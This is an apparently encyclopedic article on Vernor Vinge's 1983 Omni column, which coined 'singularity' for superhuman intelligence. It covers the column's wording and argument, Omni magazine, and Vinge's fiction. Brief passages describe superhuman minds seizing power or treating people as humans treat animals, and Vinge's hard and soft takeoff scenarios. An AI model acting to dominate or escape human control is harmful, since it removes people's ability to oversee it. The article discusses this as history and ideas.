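# Vernor Vinge's 1983 Omni essay and the first use of "singularity" for superhuman intelligence

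## What was the January 1983 essay, and who wrote it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when greater-than-human intelligence comes into being, after which people can no longer foresee or understand what happens. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) gave the idea this name. He first used the word in this sense in print in January 1983, in a one-page opinion column for the American magazine *Omni*. He expanded on the idea ten years later in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

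The column has no title of its own. It appeared on page 10 under "First Word", the heading of *Omni*'s opening opinion column, which a different guest wrote each month. Vinge told readers that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. "When this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity," he wrote, and he compared the change to the twisted space and time at the center of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage as the earliest example in its *Singularity* entry. The dictionary's editors ask readers for examples from before 1983, but the entry, last revised in November 2023, lists none. The column is therefore the oldest known printed use of the word in this sense, though an older one could still turn up.

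Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, gave the column's length as 711 words, but in January 2001 he told the science fiction trade magazine *Locus* that it was a 900-word piece. The 711 figure is more trustworthy, partly because he gave the other from memory, eighteen years after the column appeared. He also gave round word counts for nearly all his stories before 1981, such as 14,000 for one from 1966, but exact counts for his shorter pieces from 1981 on, such as 30,108 and 10,781. This suggests that he had the later pieces as computer files and used a program to count the words.

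History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* wrongly dates the column to January 1993, probably through confusion with the symposium paper of March 1993. Vinge listed it under 1983 in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his university's website, and described it as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." Josh Calder scanned the page from the magazine, and a blogger using the name Socrates (2012) posted the scan in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. The issue was volume 5, number 4, and according to Author Wars' *Omni, January 1983* it had 132 pages and cost $2.50.

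### Vinge in 1982

Vinge was thirty-eight and taught at San Diego State University when the column appeared. He grew up in Okemos, Michigan, graduated from Michigan State University, and received a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. His thesis dealt with functional analysis and geometric function theory, which studies functions of complex numbers by how they reshape regions of the plane. Mathematicians in that field routinely work with singularities, in the mathematical sense of the word.

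Vinge moved into computer science in the mid-1970s. His non-fiction before 1983 consisted of two papers in pure mathematics, one of them co-written; a co-written paper on using Saturn's moon Titan as a brake for spacecraft; and a proposal about software piracy in the computer magazine *Byte*. An article on teaching the programming language Forth followed in the spring of 1983. None of these was about artificial intelligence. Vinge came to the question as a teacher of computing who wrote fiction. In a 2003 interview for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked him whether the idea owed more to science fiction or to mathematics. Vinge said that he could not tell, and that his mathematical training did not specially qualify him to reach such conclusions.

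Vinge wrote slowly, mostly in the summer and over the Christmas break. By the end of 1982 he had published thirteen shorter works of fiction and two novels. The ones relevant here are about minds that grow beyond the ordinary human range.

"Bookworm, Run!", Vinge's first sale in the United States, appeared in *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, Norman, is a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given roughly human intelligence and a radio link from his brain to a huge computer database. The link accidentally gives him access to the United States government's main files. He learns at once that he has committed a serious crime, works out an escape route from the building's plans, and identifies the Soviet spies in the nearby town by putting together facts that nobody had connected. The army catches him as he nears the limit of the radio link, and it learns from the captured spies that the Soviet Union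 has done the same thing to a dog. The story ends with the prospect of an arms race in boosted intelligence.

In that story, greater intelligence comes from what Vinge called intelligence amplification, in which a computer extends a living brain, rather than from a thinking machine built from scratch. He did not claim to have invented the idea. In the reading list to his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", printed in the magazine *If* in 1962, as the earliest story he knew of in which intelligence is amplified by linking a brain to a computer. He told Blaschke that the end of "Bookworm, Run!" touches on how radically things might change, though it doesn't use the word "singularity".

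The obvious next story was about the first human being with an amplified mind, and Vinge tried to sell one to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. As Vinge later told it, Campbell refused, saying that Vinge could not write such a story and neither could anyone else. An author can imagine the thoughts of a chimpanzee who becomes as clever as a person, but not those of a character far cleverer than the author. Vinge's 1983 column extends much the same difficulty from a single character to the whole future.

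Vinge kept writing about such characters, within limits he could manage. The heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), is a misfit on her primitive planet because of her "unprecedented Intelligence", according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry. *True Names*, a novella published in February 1981, made his name. In it, hackers meet as invented characters inside a shared computer world, an early version of what later writers called cyberspace, and face an opponent there who seeks absolute power over the real world. The hackers who fight him gain, through the machines they command, mental abilities that no unaided person has.

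By late 1982 the novella had technical readers who used computer networks. The SF-LOVERS Digest (1982), an electronic newsletter in which network users discussed science fiction, listed *True Names* among its topics on 7 December, about a month before the date on the *Omni* issue. One entry in a table of contents is weak evidence of fame, however.

### The panel of 1982

In a 2001 *Locus* interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes at length, Vinge said that the word "singularity" came to him on a scientific panel in 1982, and that this was the first time he used the term "technological singularity". He reasoned that if people ever produced an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be very different. The creative impulse would no longer come from people, so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

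Two years later, Vinge told Blaschke specifically that the panel took place at AAAI-82, the 1982 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He gave the same year and university in a 2008 interview that David Orban made available in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. In that interview, Vinge also said that he first met and talked with the robotics researcher Hans Moravec at the conference. According to Vinge, Moravec already knew the idea and agreed with all of it, except that he would not have used the word "singularity".

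If Vinge remembered the conversation correctly, he could not claim sole credit for the idea, because Moravec, a specialist in the field, had reached the same conclusion without him and only the name was new to Moravec. Vinge told *Locus* that others had talked about such ideas before him, and he told Blaschke that he had since discovered a 1960s paper by the British statistician I. J. Good that stated them very clearly.

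Who else spoke on the Carnegie-Mellon panel is unknown. It is unclear from Vinge's account whether Moravec sat on the panel or simply talked to him at the conference. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, but his presence on the panel is unconfirmed. According to a summary of the afterword in The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, Minsky expected machines to take over tasks that need intellectual effort, including programming, and warned that such automation could be dangerous.

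The only evidence for what Vinge said that day is therefore his own memory. He gave his three accounts between nineteen and twenty-six years later. All three agree on the year, and the later two agree on the place. This is some support, though people tend to repeat a story the way they have told it before. His memory for figures was loose. Besides the 900 words, he spoke to Blaschke of his views "since 1981" moments after dating the panel to 1982. Nothing in the accounts is implausible, and a remark at a conference in 1982 could easily have become a column in the January 1983 issue. That column is the earliest firm evidence. The passage from it in the dictionary has "a kind of singularity" and "this singularity", without the adjective "technological" that Vinge remembered using on the panel.

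### What "singularity" meant before 1983

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function or an equation stops giving a finite or defined value. For example, the function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It has no value at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined, but it is defined everywhere else.

Some singularities are wilder. The function e^(1/x), where e is about 2.718, is also undefined at x = 0, but it behaves differently on each side of that point. At x = 0.1 its value is about 22,000, and at x = –0.1 it is about 0.00005. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any distance of zero, so it does not approach any single number. Mathematicians call this an essential singularity.

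A singularity can also arise in time. If a quantity x starts at 1 and its rate of growth always equals its square, dx/dt = x², the solution is x = 1/(1 – t). The quantity reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and at time 1 it has no value. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate equals the quantity itself, and the quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every moment, so even growth that keeps getting faster does not necessarily produce a singularity.

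Physicists borrowed the word for places where their equations break down in this way. The best-known case comes from general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time. A black hole is a region where matter has collapsed so far that not even light can escape its gravity. For a black hole that does not rotate, the theory gives a stretching force on a falling object that grows as 1/r³, where r is the distance from the centre, so halving the distance makes the force eight times as strong. At r = 0, the singularity, the formula has no value. Most physicists take this as a sign that general relativity fails there and that a better theory would give some other answer.

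A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from inside which no signal can reach an outside observer. It is distinct from the singularity, where the equations of general relativity break down. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. The stretching force there is very large but finite, and the equations still work on both sides of the boundary.

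Vinge's use of the word keeps part of this. He told Blaschke that the creation of minds cleverer than people qualifies as a singularity because people living before the change cannot know what the world will be like after it. This is a claim about the limits of prediction, and in a written exchange with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Vinge agreed that his version of a singularity does not imply that anything becomes infinite. His image in *Omni* was the centre of a black hole, but in his 2008 interview with Orban he spoke of the event horizon.

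## What kind of magazine was Omni, and what was its "First Word" column for?

*Omni* was an American monthly magazine that mixed science reporting, science fiction and articles on the paranormal. Kathy Keeton and Bob Guccione, who ran the men's magazine *Penthouse*, launched it in October 1978. Keeton had the idea of combining science and science fiction in one magazine. Guccione took charge of the design, so *Omni* looked much like *Penthouse* without the nudes. Dick Teresi, who wrote the original proposal for the magazine, was its editor from October 1981 to June 1984, including when Vinge's column appeared.

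The science articles ranged from demanding to breathless, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Omni*, and some dealt with subjects such as parapsychology, which interested Keeton. *OMNI Magazine, Issue 1* (2023), a designer's look through the first issue, lists a column on how pollution, including radiation, spreads from the Earth into space, and another on viruses and vaccination. A column called "UFO Update" came two pages later. The same issue had an interview with the physicist Freeman Dyson, and in March 1982 the magazine interviewed Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA.

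*Omni* also published sceptics. Its May 1981 issue had a "UFO Update" about sightings in China, but on the last page James Randi, a magician who made a career of exposing supposed psychics, gave mock awards for gullibility. In June 1982 the magazine examined how the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of its contributors, promoted himself commercially. *Omni*'s readers were therefore used to bold claims from people who varied widely in reliability.

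Science-fiction writers valued *Omni* mainly because it paid the highest rates in the field, and it had high prestige among them although it usually printed only two or three stories an issue. George R. R. Martin's "Sandkings", from August 1979, won the Hugo, the Nebula and the Locus, the three main American science-fiction awards of the time. The fiction editors did not insist on scientific rigour. Ben Bova, the first of them, had just spent seven years editing *Analog*, which had printed Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", and he seemed determined not to produce a second *Analog*. *Omni* was therefore a less natural market for Vinge's technically minded stories than its subject matter might suggest.

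It also reached far more people than the specialist magazines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that circulation at times topped one million and dates the peak to 1988, but it gives no figure for 1983. Reported print circulation was still more than 700,000 near the end of the print run in the mid-1990s, so several hundred thousand copies is a cautious guess for the issue with Vinge's column. *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*, a quick success for the field, passed 100,000 within a year of its launch in 1977. Many of *Omni*'s readers were not science-fiction fans. Black Gate's *Omni Magazine, November 1979* recalls flipping through copies in a doctor's waiting room in about 1983.

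### The First Word column

Each issue opened with First Word and closed with a column called Last Word. Vinge later described his 1983 column as an "OpEd piece", meaning a signed opinion article by someone outside a newspaper's staff. In the magazine's early years, however, insiders often wrote First Word. An index at Emory University credits Bova, by then *Omni*'s editor, with the columns for February and March 1980.

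Bova wrote the column again in May 1981 to explain why a science magazine printed fiction. He argued that *Omni* set out to examine the future in every way it could, through features, regular columns and interviews with leading thinkers, and that science fiction showed "dimensions of the future that cannot be seen in any other way." According to The Awl, the piece defended science fiction as a kind of strain test for science. Twenty months later, Vinge used the same column to put a limit on that ambition, because if people could not understand the world after greater minds arrived, fiction could not show it to them either.

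The table lists some of the other authors. Its sources are the index at Emory University, *Omni January 1985* on FantLab (a Russian science fiction database), and the online catalogue Author Wars.

| Issue | Author | Position or reputation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 1980 | Ben Bova | Editor of *Omni* | Emory University |
| April 1980 | Frank Herbert | Author of the novel *Dune* | Emory University |
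| May 1981 | Ben Bova | Editor of *Omni* | The Awl |
| May 1982 | Edwin Kintner | Former head of the US government's fusion-energy program | Author Wars |
| January 1983 | Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and science-fiction writer | Vinge |
| March 1983 | Robert Prehoda | Writer on suspended animation and longer human life | Author Wars |
| April 1983 | Marvin Minsky | Artificial-intelligence researcher at MIT | Author Wars |
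| June 1984 | G. A. Keyworth | Science adviser to President Reagan | Author Wars |
| January 1985 | Ben Bova | Novelist, no longer on the staff | FantLab |
| May 1985 | Marvin Minsky | As above | Author Wars |
| July 1986 | Arthur C. Clarke | Science-fiction writer | Author Wars |

The list is only a sample, but it shows the range of contributors. Kintner had run a large government research program, Keyworth advised the president on science, and Herbert and Clarke were famous novelists. The editors evidently wanted people with a strong view of the future, whether or not they held a scientific post. As a guest, Vinge resembled Herbert and Clarke at least as much as Minsky, so his appearance in the column doesn't show that specialists accepted his forecast.

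Minsky is the most interesting of the others, because he wrote only three months after Vinge and had helped found the field that Vinge's forecast depended on. Author Wars' *First Word (Omni, Apr 1983)* lists his name and the date but not his argument. The best guide to his thinking at the time is *Why People Think Computers Can't*, which he published in late 1982 in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He began with the public's conviction that computers cannot really think. Most people, he wrote, suspected that a machine gives only an illusion of thought, does only what its programmer told it to do, and has no feelings. He said engineers built the first computers for huge numerical calculations and regarded them as devices for mindless arithmetic.

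Minsky was arguing with people who doubted that a machine could think at all. Vinge assumed that greater-than-human intelligence was possible and wrote about what would follow, so to a reader who shared those doubts, he had skipped the most contested step.

There is no evidence that the editors chose Minsky as a reply to Vinge. He may simply have suited the April issue, which also included Kathleen Stein's article "Robo-Shock!" (Author Wars, *Robo-Shock!*). Zebra Books reprinted the article in 1986 in a paperback collection of *Omni* articles on high technology.

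### The January 1983 issue

Teresi was executive editor of the January 1983 issue, and Ellen Datlow was fiction editor. Its fiction included Kate Wilhelm's novelette "The Mind of Medea". According to Telltale Books' *The Mind of Medea*, Harlan Ellison later included the novelette in *Medea: Harlan's World* (1985), an anthology of stories set on a single invented world. The issue's cover painting also appeared on an edition of Stephen King's story collection *Night Shift*.

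The January 1983 issue was thin, at 132 pages. The April issue had 148 pages and the October issue 228, according to Author Wars' *Omni, April 1983* and the same catalogue's entry for October. Advertising took up a good part of any issue. The Awl estimates that the 138-page May 1981 issue had fewer than 87 pages of editorial matter. If the proportion was similar in January 1983, Vinge had one of about eighty editorial pages.

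FantLab's contents list for January 1985 shows First Word on page 6, followed by "Omnibus", which introduced the contributors, "Communications", which printed readers' letters, and a page called "Forum". Next came short columns on space, technology and artificial intelligence, then "Continuum", a section of brief news items. The long features and stories came after that. The July 1980 issue, Omni (1980), had its opening departments in nearly the same order, so the arrangement in January 1983 was probably much the same. Readers who started at the front would have reached Vinge's forecast before any of the magazine's science reporting.

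British readers probably saw Vinge's column too. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the British edition usually had a different First Word from the American one from early 1980, but the two editions became the same again with the first or second issue of volume 5 (October or November 1982). Vinge's column was in the fourth issue of that volume.

A page of 711 words had room for a forecast, a memorable image and a few consequences, but not for notes, references, a definition of intelligence or evidence about the speed of computers. Vinge also could not assume that his readers knew any mathematics. That may be one reason he compared his turning point to a black hole, which appeared often in popular science, and did not explain what "singularity" meant in his own field. When he returned to the subject in 1993, he had space to quote earlier authors and list his sources. We therefore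 can't infer much from the shortness of the 1983 column about how far he had worked out the argument by then.

A full-length feature took much more work than a "First Word" column. In October 1983 the novelist Greg Bear travelled from San Diego to Los Angeles and San Francisco to research an article on computer graphics for *Omni*. He interviewed the heads of film-effects companies and gathered hundreds of pictures. *Omni* paid him but never printed the article, as Bear (1984) explained in *The Machineries of Joy* when he published it himself. Vinge's essay needed no interviews or pictures and took up only one page.

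### Computers and thinking machines in Omni, 1981–83

*Omni* often wrote about computers, but mostly as tools. In the May 1981 issue, the physicist Gerard O'Neill, best known for his plans for space colonies, described the world a century ahead in his essay "2081". He named five technologies that would drive change: computers, automation, space colonies, communications and energy. Long before 2081, he predicted, a machine the size of a business card would hold as much information as a good-sized library. In this forecast, the computer stores the information and a person still reads it. Vinge's column called this kind of fairly detailed long-range forecast into question.

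In July 1982, *Omni* published "Burning Chrome", a story by the young Vancouver writer William Gibson. It contained the first printed use of the word "cyberspace", Gibson's name for the kind of shared computer world that Vinge had described in *True Names* seventeen months earlier. The blog post xirdalium's *omni collection online* shows the story's opening on page 72. The first part of the story was followed directly by an article about *Tron*, Disney's film about a man trapped inside a computer, with stills of its computer-generated images across pages 82 and 83. Vinge's new use of "singularity" appeared in the magazine six months after "Burning Chrome". *Omni* was also almost certainly the first popular magazine to print the word "nanotechnology", on its November 1986 cover, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

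By April 1983 *Omni* had a regular column headed "Artificial Intelligence". Author Wars' catalogue *Artificial Intelligence* lists four titles for that year: Phoebe Hoban's "Deep-Disk Storage" (April), "Literate Computers" (September) and "Laser Cards" (December), and Peter J. Ognibene's "Computerized Flight" (October). Only "Literate Computers" sounds like a piece about machines that understand anything; the others sound like pieces about data storage and aviation. *Omni* seems to have used "artificial intelligence", at least some of the time, as a loose label for new computer technology.

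Bear's unprinted article shows how an optimist who knew the subject well saw the future of computers a year after Vinge's column. He thought the human mind was far more complicated than any computer of the day, and that computers could not intuit anything and needed every detail spelled out. He also expected them to become cheap enough for people to make realistic films at home. By the end of the century, he wrote, a kind of visual typewriter might bring any imagined scene to life, and the main requirements would be time and talent rather than money. Instead of computers helping more people create, Vinge expected the creative impulse to pass from people altogether.

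## What does the essay claim, and how does its argument run?

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes five consecutive sentences, 92 words, from Vinge's column. They contain his forecast, his comparison with a black hole and his conclusion about science fiction, so a reader can follow this short argument without the rest of the column. The dictionary's page reference, "10/2", means the second column of page 10, so some of Vinge's text comes before the passage. He may have given reasons there for claims that the passage doesn't support.

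### The passage, sentence by sentence

Vinge begins the passage with a forecast: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." The verb "create" excludes visitors from space and the slow evolution of the species, but it leaves the method open. Vinge doesn't mention computers, and the word "intelligences" fits altered human beings as well as machines. His fiction until then had dealt more with animals with boosted intelligence and people linked to computers than with machines that think on their own. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), an address to a computing association, lists four routes to the same event, all of which fit the 1983 sentence. Research into artificial intelligence might succeed, the internet might come to life, people might extend their own minds through ever closer links with computers, or small communicating processors might spread through the physical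 world until the whole network woke up.

Vinge's word "greater" is vague. A mind might be greater because it is faster, knows more, or has thoughts that no person could follow at any speed. Norman, the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", had roughly human intelligence and an enormous library, and readers had no trouble understanding him. A mind that was only faster could explain itself slowly. Vinge says next that the world will become incomprehensible, which would require minds of the third kind.

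When people create such minds, Vinge writes, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", which he also calls "an intellectual transition". He places the singularity at the moment of creation, not in a later period when the new minds gradually gain power. He writes "a kind of" to show that he is using the scientific word loosely. He compares the transition to the center of a black hole because both are impenetrable, and says the world will pass "far beyond our understanding".

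Vinge's "our" could refer to the people of 1983, who cannot know in advance what the later world will be like, or to everyone, including people alive at the time, who would be unable to make sense of what they saw. The second claim is much stronger. A medieval farmer could not have predicted an airport, but one who arrived at an airport could learn what it was for. The words "far beyond" suggest that Vinge meant the stronger claim, that nobody could learn to understand the new world. His conclusion about fiction needs only the claim about prediction, because the writer imagining the story lives before the change.

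Vinge then turns to science fiction writers, some of whom he believes the singularity "already haunts", though he names none of them. He could have included himself. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, an interview about his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), he recalled that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that did not come true for twenty or thirty years, and said that keeping ahead had since become very hard. A friend who read *True Names* just after it came out told him it was too far out, but when she read it again four years later she found it too conventional. This is evidence of fast change, which is a milder problem than the one in the column, because a writer overtaken by events has at least imagined the right kind of thing.

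Vinge then makes the strongest claim in the passage, that the singularity rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future, one in which people travel between the stars. In science fiction, extrapolation means building a future by carrying present knowledge and trends forward. The claim is limited to "realistic" extrapolation, since anyone can still write about star empires as fantasy. Vinge argues that a writer who follows the trends honestly will arrive at greater-than-human intelligence before interstellar travel.

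Vinge doesn't defend that order of events in the passage, but it was a reasonable assumption in 1983. The space probe Voyager 1 was moving at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed, a journey to the nearest star, a little over four light years away, would take roughly 75,000 years. A ship would have to go a thousand times faster to get there in 75 years. Vinge had co-written a paper on slowing spacecraft at Titan, so he knew something about the difficulty.

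In the last sentence, Vinge gives the practical, grimly humorous advice that to write a story set more than a century ahead, "one needs a nuclear war in between". The dictionary prints the rest, after a dash, as "and progress enough so that the world remains intelligible."

That ending is hard to reconcile with the sentences before it. Vinge has just argued that progress will make the future unintelligible, so a writer who wants an intelligible world should want less of it. The grammar is also odd, because "enough so that" reads as if it belonged to a verb. If Vinge wrote that the war was there to slow progress enough so that the world remains intelligible, the sentence would be ordinary English and would fit his argument. A typesetter or transcriber may have lost or misread a word, but this is a guess. The printed words also make strained sense if the writer needs a war to prevent the greater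 minds, and then enough recovery to give the characters a civilization that readers recognize. On either reading, the war keeps technology below the level at which people could build greater minds.

### The argument in steps

The passage contains five steps, which differ in how much support Vinge gives them.

1. **People will soon create minds greater than their own.** Vinge asserts this. The passage contains no evidence for it.
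2. **When they do, history reaches a singularity.** This gives the event a name and adds little else.
3. **After that, the world is beyond human understanding.** Vinge asserts this as well. The black hole illustrates what he means, but it is not a reason to believe him.
4. **Realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future is therefore impossible.** This follows if the greater minds arrive before starships do. Vinge leaves that condition unstated.
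5. **A story about a time more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear war first.** This follows only in part. The story needs something that prevents the greater minds, and a war is one candidate.

Vinge argues only for his claims about fiction. He gives no argument that greater-than-human minds are coming soon or that nobody will understand the world they make. His later writings and interviews supply some of the missing reasoning.

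Marvin Minsky's opponents in 1982 doubted that a machine could think at all, and nothing in the passage would have changed their minds. A sceptic of the forecast who accepted that people might one day build a mind as good as their own could still ask why a better one should follow soon. Vinge answered this question in *Wired* in 1995. According to a collection of old predictions at Elon University, he said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to imagine people soon making, or causing to be made, smarter ones. This version begins with "if we ever succeed", whereas the column has an unconditional "will soon".

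The reply is partly persuasive. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the most that matter can achieve, and engineers don't have to fit a machine inside a skull or run it on about twenty watts. The weak point is the claim that the step from equal to better would come "soon". Engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it would know how to make another but might have little idea how to improve it. Vinge told Salon that the complexity of software was the main obstacle to intelligent computers, and complexity could slow this step as it slowed the earlier ones.

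Vinge's claim that the world would become incomprehensible most likely came from John W. Campbell's rejection of his story about an amplified human being. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay by Ramshackle Vampire, presents the column as Vinge finally accepting Campbell's point and building on it. On that reading, the point implied that greater minds would have motives people could not grasp. Extending this from one character to a whole world also requires assuming that the greater minds would decide what happens. Vinge supplied that assumption in 2001, when he told *Locus* that the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

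Campbell's point also has limits. An author who plays chess badly can write a convincing grandmaster by copying the moves of a real game, because readers only need to see what the character does, not how the character worked it out. But writers have no record of a superhuman mind at work to copy from. They could invent a brilliant result, but one that a human can think of may not show much about what such a mind would do.

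The passage also leaves unclear how "soon" fits with "more than a century". If greater minds were thirty years off, a story set forty years ahead would already face the problem, and a century would be far too long. Vinge probably meant the century as an outer limit, by which he was sure writers could no longer ignore the problem. That would put the singularity before 2083, the closest the passage comes to a date. In his 1993 paper he was much more definite, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

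### What Vinge left out of the passage

The five sentences do not address several questions that later became central to discussions of the singularity. The table lists these questions with answers that Vinge gave afterwards. The passage is only a small part of the column, so the rest may address some of these questions.

| Question | The 1983 passage | What Vinge said later |
|---|---|---|
| When will it happen? | "Soon" | Probably between 2005 and 2030 (1993) |
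| By what means? | Left open | Thinking machines, amplified human minds, the internet, or networks of small processors (2005) |
| Why would minds equal to ours lead to greater ones? | Nothing | Whoever can make the one will soon make the other, or cause it to be made (1995) |
| How long would the change take? | Nothing | Anything from a few hours to years (2005) |
| Could people influence the new minds? | Nothing | Perhaps, if the change took years and left time to plan (2005) |
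| Would it be good or bad? | No verdict | Not a disaster in itself, though it might turn into a nightmare (2005) |

The passage does not mention machines that design better machines, the runaway cycle that I. J. Good had described in 1965. Vinge's singularity arrives as soon as one greater mind exists, so his argument about fiction works without the cycle. But a single mind slightly cleverer than any human might not put the whole world beyond understanding. For the transition to be as complete as Vinge says, the new minds would have to become far more intelligent than humans, and the passage does not explain how that would happen.

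The essay's omission of control is more surprising, because Vinge had already written about a struggle for power over the world in *True Names*. In the 2005 talk, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition over days or even hours, from a "soft takeoff" over years. The hard takeoff seemed nightmarish to him, but he thought a soft one might allow time to create good feeling between people and the new minds. He also suggested that the way people treat animals was a nightmarish guide to how the new minds might treat people.

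The words "impenetrable", "knotted" and "haunts" make the passage sound uneasy, but Vinge doesn't judge whether the change would be welcome. He applies "haunts" to writers, who were losing a subject, and doesn't say that the human race would be worse off. In 2005 he called the singularity the most likely non-disastrous future, but he also joked that it was the "apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

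### Why a story would need a nuclear war

Science-fiction writers were already using nuclear war in the way Vinge describes, though for other reasons. Brians (2016), in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, divides most such stories into those about the war and its immediate consequences and those set in the more distant future. He finds considerably more of the second kind, because of a strong science-fiction tradition of adventure stories in the ruins. In these stories, the war cleared away cities and governments and gave the hero a new frontier. Vinge's readers would have known this kind of story, but his remark gave them an unfamiliar reason for the war, which is that it removes the computers and laboratories that would otherwise have produced greater minds.

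The remark also shows that the forecast is conditional. Vinge writes that people "will" create greater intelligences, but he evidently thought a large enough war would prevent this or delay it for a long time.

To see how large the war would have to be, suppose that a writer in 1983 wants to set a story in 2150 and accepts that greater minds would otherwise arrive in 2030, the end of the range that Vinge later gave. The writer has to delay them by more than 120 years. Suppose also that the war happens in 2000 and throws technology back by *s* years, and that the survivors recover at *r* times the original pace. They need *s/r* years to return to the level of 2000 and then the same thirty years as before, so the greater minds arrive in the year 2030 + *s/r*.

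If the survivors repeat history at its old speed, *r* is 1 and *s* must be more than 120, so the war must set the world back to before 1880. Survivors with libraries would probably recover faster than that. If they recover twice as fast, *r* is 2 and *s* must be more than 240, which means before 1760, when steam power was at an early stage. A war that only ruined the cities of 2000 would not be enough for the story. Either the war must destroy nearly all technical knowledge, or something must keep suppressing technology afterwards.

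A war would delay the arrival of greater minds, but Vinge doesn't mention that it would not by itself change the order in which people invent things. If greater minds come before starships without a war, they will probably come before starships after one too. So the war makes a story about the Earth in 2150 plausible, but not a story about an interstellar civilization. For that, the writer has to explain why greater minds never arrive, or why they arrive somewhere else.

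One such reason is that progress stops. In the 2005 talk, Vinge built three of his four scenarios on the future of computer hardware. Its exponential growth in performance could end in a sudden collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce the singularity. For the leveling-off scenario, he gave a half-joking rule, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The counterpoint is that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware effectiveness.

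Under this rule, each doubling of hardware speed adds the same amount to the software's effectiveness. If a computer performs a million operations a second, about 2²⁰, and its speed doubles every two years from 1983 to 2150, it goes through about 83 doublings and becomes some 10²⁵ times faster. The base-2 logarithm of its speed rises from 20 to 103, so the software becomes only about five times as effective. The exact figure depends on the unit used to measure speed, but the pattern is the same in any unit. A writer who adopts the rule can have extraordinary machines in 2150 that still do not think. But the writer must believe the rule, or at least persuade readers to, and must still explain how engineers who could not manage complex software built a starship.

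The other reason is a law of nature that limits minds. Such a law would be permanent, and no character could get around it, however clever. But nobody knows of one, so the writer has to invent it, and a story that depends on an invented law is no longer extrapolation in Vinge's sense.

### How Vinge got round the problem in his own fiction

Vinge told *Locus* in 2001 that almost all his science fiction had dealt with the singularity. In a later reprint of his 1993 paper, he remarked that one could classify space adventures by how their authors handle superhuman machines, and that writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or keeping them out of the plot. His novels use several of these tricks.

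*The Peace War*, which *Analog* serialized from May 1984, sixteen months after the column, uses the way out that Vinge had recommended. Officials at an American weapons laboratory gain control of the "bobble", a spherical field that nothing can penetrate, and use it to disarm the world's governments. War and plagues kill most of the population. The victors then rule as the Peace Authority and forbid most advanced technology. Ramshackle Vampire dismisses the book as a mediocre post-holocaust adventure, but the plot fits the arithmetic of delay rather well. Besides the war, Vinge included a government that suppressed technology for decades, and he let craftsmen called Tinkers go on improving small electronic devices under its rule. The novel thus has both a catastrophe and some progress after it, which may be as good an explanation as any of the column's puzzling last phrase.

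The delay is temporary. In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people use bobbles to travel into the future, because no time passes inside them. By the early twenty-third century, according to Ramshackle Vampire, some slightly superhuman people have worked out how to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Only two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds such projects boring. Characters who leave their bobbles after 2250 find the Earth's cities in ruins and nobody there. Two of them, Della Lu and Tunc Blumenthal, suspect that humanity became too intelligent to go on living in the ordinary world. Ramshackle Vampire takes this to be the explanation Vinge favoured, though he never confirms it.

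Of his novels, this one is closest to the column's argument, because the singularity happens and the story is set after it. To make that possible, Vinge removes the greater minds before his characters arrive and leaves the central event unexplained. His characters are in the same position as the readers of 1983. In a short afterword, Vinge said it seemed very unlikely that the human race would cleanly vanish, so he was not offering the empty Earth as a forecast.

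Both novels take place on Earth. When Vinge wrote about interstellar civilizations, he used an invented law of nature instead of a war. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy is divided into four concentric Zones of Thought, each with a different limit on minds and machines. The SF Encyclopedia describes them from the centre outward. Intelligence cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths around the galaxy's core. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, computers can achieve only limited intelligence and nothing travels faster than light. Farther out is the Beyond, where superhuman machines and faster-than-light travel are possible and countless civilizations flourish. The outermost zone is the Transcend, where intelligence becomes almost godlike.

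The scheme directly addresses the column's objection to interstellar stories. Vinge had said that greater minds would make the future unintelligible, so he put the most powerful minds in a distant part of the galaxy and the characters with human-level minds nearer the middle. The plot starts when one of the powerful minds, dormant for five billion years, wakes and begins to absorb other civilizations. People can understand the damage without understanding the mind. The scheme shares a weakness with any invented law, since no trend in 1983 or 1992 suggested that such zones exist in the galaxy.

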